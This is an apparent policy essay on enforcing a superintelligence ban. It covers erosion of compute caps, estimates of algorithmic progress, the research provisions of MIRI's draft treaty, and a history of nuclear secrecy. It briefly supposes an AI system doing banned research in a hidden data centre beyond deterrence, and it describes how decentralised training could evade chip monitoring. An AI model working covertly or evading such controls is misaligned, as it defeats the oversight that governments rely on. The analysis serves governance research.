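# Enforcing a ban on superintelligence once limits on computing power stop working

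## What compute limits do and why they wear out

Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies intend to. Some researchers want governments to ban it, at least until someone knows how to control it. Most proposals for a ban work by limiting *compute*, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. A compute limit *binds* as long as building the forbidden system requires exceeding the limit. But the compute needed for any given system keeps falling while the legal limit stays fixed.

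A language model starts out as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, a program feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), checks how well it predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to good scores. All of this is arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP, single operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP.

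Besides computing power, training depends on data and algorithms (the design of the network and the procedure for training it). These inputs can partly substitute for one another, so a developer with a better design or cleaner text can get the same result with less computation.

Compute is much easier to police than algorithms or data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on compute because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Only a handful of companies, such as TSMC, Intel, Samsung and SMIC, fabricate the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. By contrast, an algorithm fits in a text file, and anyone who has a dataset can copy it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*,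 Scher (2026) describes chips and data centres as the only input with a notable physical footprint.

### The caps in one draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published the draft in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep AI chips with more than the combined performance of 16 Nvidia H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") outside monitored sites. The draft would also restrict research.

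These limits are low enough that the treaty would have outlawed training both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues put the first at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the second at about 5 × 10^24. They chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting them too high would be a much worse mistake than setting them too low.

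The limit on chips makes the limit on FLOP enforceable because a small cluster is slow. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10^16 and take about 7.3 days to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to complete one of 10^24. These times assume 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, which no real run sustains, but 8-bit arithmetic at half speed would take just as long. Someone with sixteen hidden chips could therefore finish a run of the monitored size within weeks, but would have to hide a run of the banned size for two years.

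### How fast the margin shrinks

Two years is about a hundred times as long as a week, but algorithmic progress (better methods and better data) closes that gap. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute a fixed level of performance required over time. The requirement halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year.

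If the compute needed to train a given system falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls a hundredfold in ln(100)/ln(*r*) years, or 4.2 years for *r* = 3. If the system takes 10^24 FLOP at the start, the treaty bans it, and a hidden cluster would need two years to train it. After 2.1 years the system takes 10^23 FLOP, or 73 days on the same cluster. After 4.2 years it takes 10^22 FLOP, or about a week on hardware that nobody monitors. A run that small needs no permission, so the cap, though still law, no longer prevents anyone from training the system.

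The 4.2 years is the time it takes for an AI system that needs 10^24 FLOP to train on the day the treaty enters into force to need only 10^22. Such a system may fall well short of superintelligence, so it could take longer before someone can build superintelligence in a garage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with the methods of that day. If progress cuts the required compute threefold each year, it would take 12.6 years to fall to 10^22. The proposed low ceiling therefore delays superintelligence further, though nobody can say by how much.

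The rate matters a great deal, but it is poorly known. Ho and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, so the 4.2 years could be anywhere from 1.1 to 12. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares their central value of eight months with two similar estimates from 2025. A guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, works out at a halving every 6 months, and a study of falling prices works out at 7½. Other estimates are much faster. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given benchmark score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them to get a rate for each score. The median rate is 16-fold a year, and an average that weights the scores by the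 author's judgement is about 60-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^24 FLOP to become 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 4.2 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, median rate, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, forecast for the following year | 20× (80% interval 2× to 200×) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |

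Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues counted only pretraining, whereas the later figures include reinforcement learning and everything else after pretraining. The later figures also measure catch-up, which is how quickly followers reproduce an old result with less compute. That is the right quantity for a ban, since anyone violating it would be a follower. But some catch-up probably comes from tuning models to the benchmarks, and some from training on the output of stronger models, which would stop improving once a ban held.

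Individual training runs also support the high estimates. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU hours to train, while a Llama model that performed no better took 30.8 million on better chips. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, describes a run that matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting unseen text with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The run used somewhat over 10^23 FLOP, about half of what GPT-3 took in 2020, and cost half a million dollars. The treaty would have required approval for this run but not banned it. Sixteen H100s could do that much arithmetic in under four months, though a model of that size might not fit in their memory.

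### Why loss is a poor clock

The most striking figures of late 2026 concern pretraining loss, the measure Magic used for its comparison. Loss is the average of −log *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of eight represents the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

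In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures and proposed using loss as a yardstick for industry-wide safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain then fitted trend lines to the losses of thirteen OpenAI models for METR, which evaluates AI systems (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

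That does not mean compute caps now erode seven times as fast, because loss falls both when a developer finds a better method and when it uses more compute, and the trend line does not separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and spare compute within a few months. If so, the 2026 gains came from clearing a backlog and are weak evidence about 2028. The commenter does not claim to know this, and the published data cannot settle it.

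Loss also does not track capability closely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously through later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows progress on three of four capability measures speeding up around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, while OpenAI's loss was flat.

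So a government that tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress of 2023 to 2025. How long a compute cap lasts depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, though the estimate is very uncertain. At tenfold a year, the hundredfold margin lasts two years. The historical rate of threefold a year now looks like the slow end of the range, at least if research continues as before.

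### What it costs to make a discovery

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, so a cap on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how many past innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models, and added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, and about half under a limit on total operations of around 10^21 FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-2. The list includes the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used eight graphics chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The sixteen H100s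 that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could repeat all of their training runs in about forty minutes.

Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the research took more compute than they report. But Barnett points out that researchers short of compute would waste less of it and would look for ideas that take little compute to test. The stronger reason for doubt is that the compute in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and around a thousand H100s. A cap at the treaty's level would hinder that kind of research far more than it would have hindered research in 2017.

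*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much compute individual innovations save. The researchers trained small models with particular improvements removed, and compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. They expressed each saving as a compute-equivalent gain, *f*(*C*), meaning that if the old method needs compute *C* to reach some performance, the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*). For most innovations, *f* was modest and did not change with *C*, and the combined gain from these innovations was less than tenfold.

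For the transformer, *f* grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain at a modest level of performance and a 29-fold gain at a better one. Above a floor that no model can beat, loss falls roughly as *C*^(−α) for the old method and *C*^(−β) for the new one. If β is larger than α, *f*(*C*) grows without limit, in proportion to *C*^(1 − α/β). Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all the innovations they studied. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over a decade. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation.

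If they are right, the threefold yearly rate overstates how fast progress would be under a cap. Developers were multiplying their compute about fourfold a year while that rate was being recorded, and much of the apparent progress came from a few old ideas that saved more as compute grew. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a design that saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP may save a factor of 4 at 10^25. If compute were held at 10^20 FLOP, the saving would stay at 1.1.

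Progress at small scale does not stop altogether, though. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Better data produced a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year, which would use up the hundredfold margin in a little over seven years. Most of the gain came from data, which a restriction on algorithms alone would not affect.

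Barnett's result and that of Gundlach and colleagues have opposite implications for enforcement. If Barnett is right that half of all useful ideas need fewer than eight H100s, chip inspectors cannot stop people from developing those ideas. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable, so a government would have to focus on the researchers instead. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important ideas show their worth only in large runs, a secret project must either run large experiments, which inspectors can hope to detect, or guess which ideas will work at scale. Magic's engineers found that many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones.

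The findings are compatible, because Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it saved a few per cent or transformed the field. The transformer fits both findings, since it took little compute to invent and gave the largest gains to whoever had the most compute.

This should give an enforcer some comfort, but less than the phrase "only at scale" suggests. Gundlach and colleagues find their 3,360-fold gain at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in nine and a half days. A hidden cluster of the permitted size is already large enough to get most of the gains they describe. It could not be used to discover or run an algorithm that helps only above 10^24 FLOP.

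### Jumps, and methods that need little compute

The discussion above assumes that compute limits erode steadily. Governments can manage steady erosion for a while by tracking the rate and lowering the caps to match, as the MIRI draft allows, but they have little room to do so. Cutting the chip limit threefold a year would bring it from sixteen H100s to one in two and a half years. Better hardware makes this worse. A limit counted in H100-equivalents stays the same on paper when chips improve, but computing performance per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year, so the same money buys three times the performance after 4.2 years. The amount of computing power that ordinary people own therefore gets closer to the forbidden amount.

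A sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency comes without such warning. The transformer is an example, though estimates of how much compute it saved differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold saving. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and cite Ho and colleagues' work for a figure of 60. At threefold a year, a 7.2-fold saving equals 1.8 years of erosion at once, and would cut the hidden cluster's two-year run to about a hundred days. A 77-fold saving equals almost four years of erosion and would cut the run to under ten days. If the discovery were made in secret, the authorities would go on enforcing a cap that was now too high to work. Once they found out, they could still respond as before, by lowering the number of chips allowed.

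A new paradigm, a way of building highly capable AI that never needed much compute, would make that response ineffective too. No limit on chips is low enough to stop a method that runs on a few ordinary computers. Scher has this in mind when he includes rogue academics and poorly funded researchers among the people a treaty must guard against. He expects them to advance slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all. There is no trend to extrapolate, so we can't predict when one will arrive. Scher and colleagues say only that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, and that new methods of development could weaken it.

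When limits on chips fail, regulators can enforce a ban in four other ways. They can restrict research, including experiments and publications. They can monitor the people able to do that research, or the AI systems that increasingly do it in their place. They can restrict training data. Or they can outlaw any system with certain capabilities, however little compute went into it.

These measures need to be in place before the compute cap stops working. The threefold rate comes from a field that published and hired freely, and how long the cap lasts depends on how much a ban slows that field. If research continues in secret at its old pace, the cap may stop working within a few years, and the ban will then depend on the same research restrictions that failed to slow the work.

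## A draft treaty that bans research as well as large training runs

The MIRI draft caps compute and also bans some research. Article VIII defines which research the ban covers, and Article IX sets out how each state is to enforce it at home. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they propose it because they think a compute cap cannot last without it.

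### What Article VIII restricts

The article covers only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed;
- decentralised training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the FLOP limits;
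- advances in fabricating AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Better training methods would let capabilities rise under an unchanged FLOP limit. Decentralised training would undermine inspection. In an ordinary large run, many chips each process a share of the data and exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. Running a finished model takes far less traffic, so the draft would let inspectors slow the links between groups of chips until the chips could run models but not train them. A training method that needed little communication would work over these slower links, and would also let someone spread one run over many small clusters. Inspectors can watch chip production today because it is so complex and concentrated, and simpler ways of making chips would end that. More efficient chips also use less electricity, which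 makes a data centre easier to hide.

Research Controls, a division of the treaty's technical body, sorts restricted research into controlled and banned. Controlled research may go ahead if the researchers' government monitors it and opens it to review by the division. The article gives no test for telling the two categories apart, so the division would have to create one.

The draft treaty would also bar states from assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research. They could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, supply controlled tools or chips for it, or arrange collaborations on it. The list is long because a company in one country might employ someone in a second who operates chips in a third, and the drafters want all three governments to be responsible.

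Research on specific applications stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The drafters' examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

Every member state sends a representative to Research Controls, which can propose new boundaries as the field changes. The United States and China, which initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto a change. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can move a boundary at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

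The training rules reinforce the research ban above 10^22 FLOP. Any run that large may use only techniques on an approved list, so nobody could legally use a forbidden discovery in one. Below that threshold, nobody reviews the code. The draft also leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes as about what a well-funded university laboratory has. In such a laboratory, the research ban is the only part of the treaty that restricts training runs below 10^22 FLOP.

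### What each state must do at home

Under Article IX, each state creates or designates an agency, which must know the researchers who work near the restricted areas and keep them informed about what is restricted. The agency must also impose penalties that deter people and fit the offence, and the state must pass any laws this requires. The draft does not set specific penalties. Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest in a footnote that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

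The agency must also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Someone working on a legal project may find a method that makes all training more efficient, and needs a way to report it without publishing it. The agency passes these reports to Research Controls. But Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives that bears on compliance. An accidental discovery in Toronto would therefore reach the two governments best able to exploit it, and the treaty would depend on both of them not using it.

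Article IX also provides for international checks, such as interviews with researchers and auditors inside risky organisations.

### The earlier version

The November draft revises an earlier draft treaty, which had a broader ban and which MIRI researchers wrote to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's website has the full text of the earlier draft, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and gives the research provisions separately as *Article VIII* and *Article IX*.

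| | Book's draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| General methods | Any gain in capability, or in the efficiency of development, deployment or use | Significant gains in capability, or dramatic cuts in compute |
| Training on ordinary hardware | Restricts all methods optimised for consumer hardware | Restricts methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites or evade the FLOP limits |
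| AI other than machine learning | Restricts all research | Restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| Specific applications | No exemption in the research article | Exempt if they do not advance general capabilities |
| Approval of new boundaries | Majority of a 15-member council | Consensus of the United States and China |
| Tracking of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

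Read literally, the book's draft would restrict research that makes an existing chatbot slightly cheaper to run. The November draft avoids that, but it uses "significantly" and "dramatically" without quantifying them. It is also less clear about data. The book's draft restricted improvements to "methods used to create frontier models", a defined term that explicitly included selecting and generating training data. The November draft still defines the term, but its Article VIII refers only to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". A company could argue that a better dataset is not a method. That would be a large gap, since much recent progress seems to come from data.

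Because of the change in voting, a government whose laboratories led in a promising new approach could keep that approach legal under the November draft by withholding its consent. Under the book's draft, a majority of the council could have widened the ban even if the United States or China objected.

### Does a cap defeat itself without a research ban?

If a treaty only capped computing power, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters as the compute needed for a forbidden system fell, and eventually monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try, so they would rather restrict the work of a small profession than inspect everybody's hardware. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, similarly argues that once people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, the measures against superintelligence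 would become more onerous and fail sooner.

The drafters also think the computing power requirement could fall a lot. People learn from far less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist.

The evidence that progress would continue under a cap alone is fairly good. Barnett found that half of past innovations would have fitted on eight H100s, and that a quarter needed almost no computation to test. That quarter were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to show that they worked, although some needed a lot of hardware to try out. He concludes that caps probably need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks. Barnett is a co-author of the treaty, but Epoch AI's outside estimate also suggests that progress would continue. Its 80 per cent range is a 2-fold to 50-fold fall in required compute each year,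 which would use up the hundredfold margin in between 1.2 and 6.6 years.

Saying that a cap on training runs "defeats itself" is still too strong. If the most valuable algorithms bring large gains only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a cap slows the progress that weakens it. A government that wanted a five-year pause might manage with a cap alone if it kept lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues' argument holds for the halt they want, which could last for decades because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

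This would also hold for short halts if AI systems took over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software. If such a loop can sustain itself, capabilities could rise quickly without new chips, and limits on hardware would hardly matter.

The drafters also need the research ban to work, but they can only guess how well it would. Scher expects a ban to cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. According to a guess on the book's website, making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter 99.9 per cent of people.

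A simple model shows how much depends on such guesses. Let *r* be the factor by which required compute fell each year before the ban, *E* the share of research effort that survives it, and λ a measure of how strongly progress responds to effort. The hundredfold margin then lasts ln(100)/(*E*^λ ln *r*) years. If a tenth of the effort survives and progress is proportional to effort (λ = 1), the margin lasts 42 years at the historical threefold rate and 17 years at the 16-fold rate. But much research duplicates other research, so cutting nine-tenths of it may reduce progress by much less. With λ = ½, the margin lasts 13 years at the threefold rate and 5 years at the 16-fold rate.

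So a research ban could turn a few years into a few decades, or only triple the time. The model also assumes that people do the research, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI system working on algorithms in a hidden data centre.

### How the definition would treat one paper

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, is a good test case because we now know what it led to. The paper presented the design mainly as a way to translate between languages. Translation is a specific application, so a regulator applying Article VIII in 2017 would have looked first at the exemption. The exemption also requires that the research not advance general cognitive capabilities, and the regulator would have had little evidence to judge that by. The systems in the paper were not general-purpose, and nobody had yet built a chatbot from a transformer.

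If the regulator had asked about efficiency instead, the answer would have depended on the scale of the test. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the compute available, so a small trial would have understated it. Today's estimates of the saving range from about 7-fold to 77-fold, and someone would still have to decide whether a sevenfold saving is "dramatic". No other part of the treaty would have covered the paper, because all its experiments together used 1/250 of the compute at which a run needs approval.

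The regulator would probably have allowed the transformer paper. The book's draft treaty covers network designs, requires only some improvement and exempts no applications, so it would more clearly have restricted the paper. The treaty would also have restricted hundreds of papers that led nowhere.

The same difficulty would arise in medicine. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to train a scan-reading model on a tenth of the usual number of scans. If the method exploits the similarity between the left and right sides of the body, it is useless for language models and plainly legal. If it chooses the most informative examples, it might also work for text, and would then cut the pretraining compute for a language model of the same size to a tenth. That looks like restricted research. If it goes over the smaller dataset ten times, it saves no compute and would be restricted only if it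 made general-purpose models significantly more capable.

The laboratory's paper may not show whether the method would also work on general-purpose models, because it reports only on scans. To find out, Research Controls would have to test the method on such a model, which is the kind of experiment the treaty restricts. The safest course for an official would be to classify the method as controlled and monitor the laboratory. If officials did that with every method that might transfer, they would end up monitoring much of applied machine learning.

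### Objections and replies

When MIRI posted the draft online, one commenter summarized Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as research towards general AI and bans it. The commenter suggested some firmer tests, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. Researchers might have to name a narrow task in advance, or show that their system stops working without knowledge specific to its field. Or the treaty might ban any method that others can successfully apply in a different field. That last test would have banned the transformer, but only after someone had tried it in another field. The commenter also worried that a committee under pressure to permit more could easily seem to have drawn a good boundary when it had not. One of the drafters replied that the team had no good answers yet about the article's details. Seven months later, Scher's paper on verification still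 left open which research to restrict.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would forgo some benefits of AI, but they hope the research ban will do negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be fairly broad within it. The most serious objection comes from people who share their fears. Another commenter agreed that the world might need to halt for decades but called the research ban a mistake, because it would slow research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The halt is meant to give researchers time for that work, and more capable models would help them, both as test subjects and as assistants. Others replied that safety researchers who needed more compute could apply to the international body for it. The draft allows larger training runs for safety evaluations, but its research article has no exemption for alignment, so it would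 still restrict a method that made models both safer and more capable.

Restricting what scientists may publish raises legal problems as well as moral ones. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that a ban on AI research might conflict with the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. American courts have never settled how far the government may forbid the publication of technical ideas. A government could begin with measures that raise fewer legal questions, such as withdrawing research funding.

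Scher argues that people who say AI research could never be banned are used to an unregulated field. He points out that developing biological weapons is illegal and that anyone who tries to build a bomb is likely to be investigated by the police. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because private companies build AI, the same advances make it both useful and dangerous, and much of the world does not yet see it as a threat. The market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments banned in the 1980s was worth around $10 billion, whereas Nvidia, a single AI chip company, was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. The size of a market and a company's share valuation are different measures, but the gap in what people stand to lose is still enormous.

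A government could also abuse the ban. The drafters admit that tracking researchers and centralising AI hardware could serve authoritarian ends. They answer that superintelligence would be worse, since one to ten people might control it, and they propose narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. This comparison is a reason to prefer the ban to a race, but it doesn't show how the safeguards would restrain a government that ignores its own courts. Scher's later paper lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the main risks of monitoring.

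Governments may also enforce the ban too leniently. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on AI treaties that predates the MIRI draft, argues that Chinese regulators have no real independence, and that AI laboratories and local officials would press them to bend a treaty's rules little by little. Article IX relies on such national agencies. The same agency might pursue a dissident academic and overlook a well-connected company.

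Finally, thousands of people already know how to build advanced AI, and the ban would not change that. It restricts improvements in order to prevent the next discovery. Teachers could presumably go on explaining the methods of 2025, and the FLOP limits are meant to stop people from using those methods on a large scale. According to the book's website, no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and the police and intelligence agencies would deal with the 0.1 per cent who carry on regardless. Out of tens of thousands of researchers, that would be a few dozen people. Only eight people wrote the transformer paper, though they had a large company behind them and a whole field ready to build on their work.

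Some of the know-how is still private. Scher estimates that if the leading companies neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind. He notes that even that lead would be hard to keep, because an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge.

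## Nuclear secrecy: from voluntary silence to information secret by law

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites American nuclear secrecy law as a precedent for its research ban. Before that law existed, a handful of physicists tried to censor themselves.

### The physicists' own censorship

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split uranium nuclei by bombarding them with neutrons. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had feared such a reaction for years. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). His British colleagues thought the reaction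 would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if they agreed to stop. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had responded to the idea with "Nuts!" Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French concluded that the plan had been dropped and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

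Szilard and his friends then persuaded Fermi to hold back Columbia's measurements, and by the end of March they had a workable scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington working on the same problem agreed.

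Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They needed to publish before anyone else to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany, and a mistaken press report had convinced them that the main facts were already public in America. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. Although only two groups in the world, in Paris and New York, had been doing this kind of experiment, they could not agree to withhold their results.

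The outbreak of war in September 1939 led scientists in France, Britain and Germany to stop publishing on fission, while those in neutral America carried on. Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940, and argued that young physicists who did the same should receive extra pay because they were giving up a chance to make their names. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee that April, according to the official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In June a paper from Berkeley revealed a first step towards making plutonium, and drew protests from as far away as Britain. Breit then persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on fission. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. The committee had no legal authority,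 but within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

Some of the withheld papers probably mattered. One reported that carbon would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Because the American figure was secret, nobody corrected their mistake. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

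The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who wrote to Stalin in April 1942 that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission. He had correctly inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, reports that a veteran of the Soviet project thought the letter may have contributed to Stalin's decision to start it, but was not sure. A public ban on AI research would reveal less, because everyone would know why the papers had stopped. But if the treaty's Research Controls division suddenly restricted one obscure line of work, people running a covert project would learn which research to look into.

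Historians disagree about how well the censorship worked. Weart concludes that late secrecy may be far better than none. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Grace's finding that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably helped bring about the stricter controls that followed.

### Information that is secret from birth

After the war Congress replaced these arrangements with a statute. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators found it difficult to draw a line between the two, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002), and Article VIII of the MIRI treaty would face the same difficulty. News of Soviet spying then increased support for stricter controls, and the Atomic Energy Act of August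 1946 controlled nearly all information of both kinds.

The Act created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and on using that material for power, except for what officials have released. Restricted Data is called "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, whereas a government document ordinarily becomes secret when an official decides that it should. Private citizens may lawfully work out Restricted Data themselves, but may not pass it to anyone without authorisation. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* suggests that the rules may well apply to AI models too.

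The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the doctrine is badly reasoned and probably unconstitutional. In comments on his essay *Liminal 1946* (2013), he explains that the doctrine's drafters were not thinking about private discoveries, because the government then had a monopoly over most nuclear technology.

Since everything starts out secret, officials mainly have to decide what to release. The 1946 Act let them release data only if publication would not harm national defence. A new Act in 1954 let them publish whatever posed no "undue risk", which left more room for judgement, and required them to keep reviewing what remained secret. Quist considers the 1946 controls stricter than any that Congress imposed before or afterwards, yet Congress loosened them within eight years, largely because companies wanted the information to build power reactors. If a similar law for AI took effect, the industry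 would already be worth trillions of dollars.

Under regulations from 1998, officials presume that information in fourteen listed areas is open and that information in six others is secret. They are to release data when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, although Quist questions whether the Act permits this. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can declare privately produced information to be Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The first such declaration under these rules, in 2001, concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

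For decades, publishers and companies usually complied when the government asked them to withhold nuclear information or stop research. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their research on centrifuges for enriching uranium. Quist knows of only one case in which the government took a private party to court for refusing.

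### The Progressive case

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, the Wisconsin magazine that had commissioned it, sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

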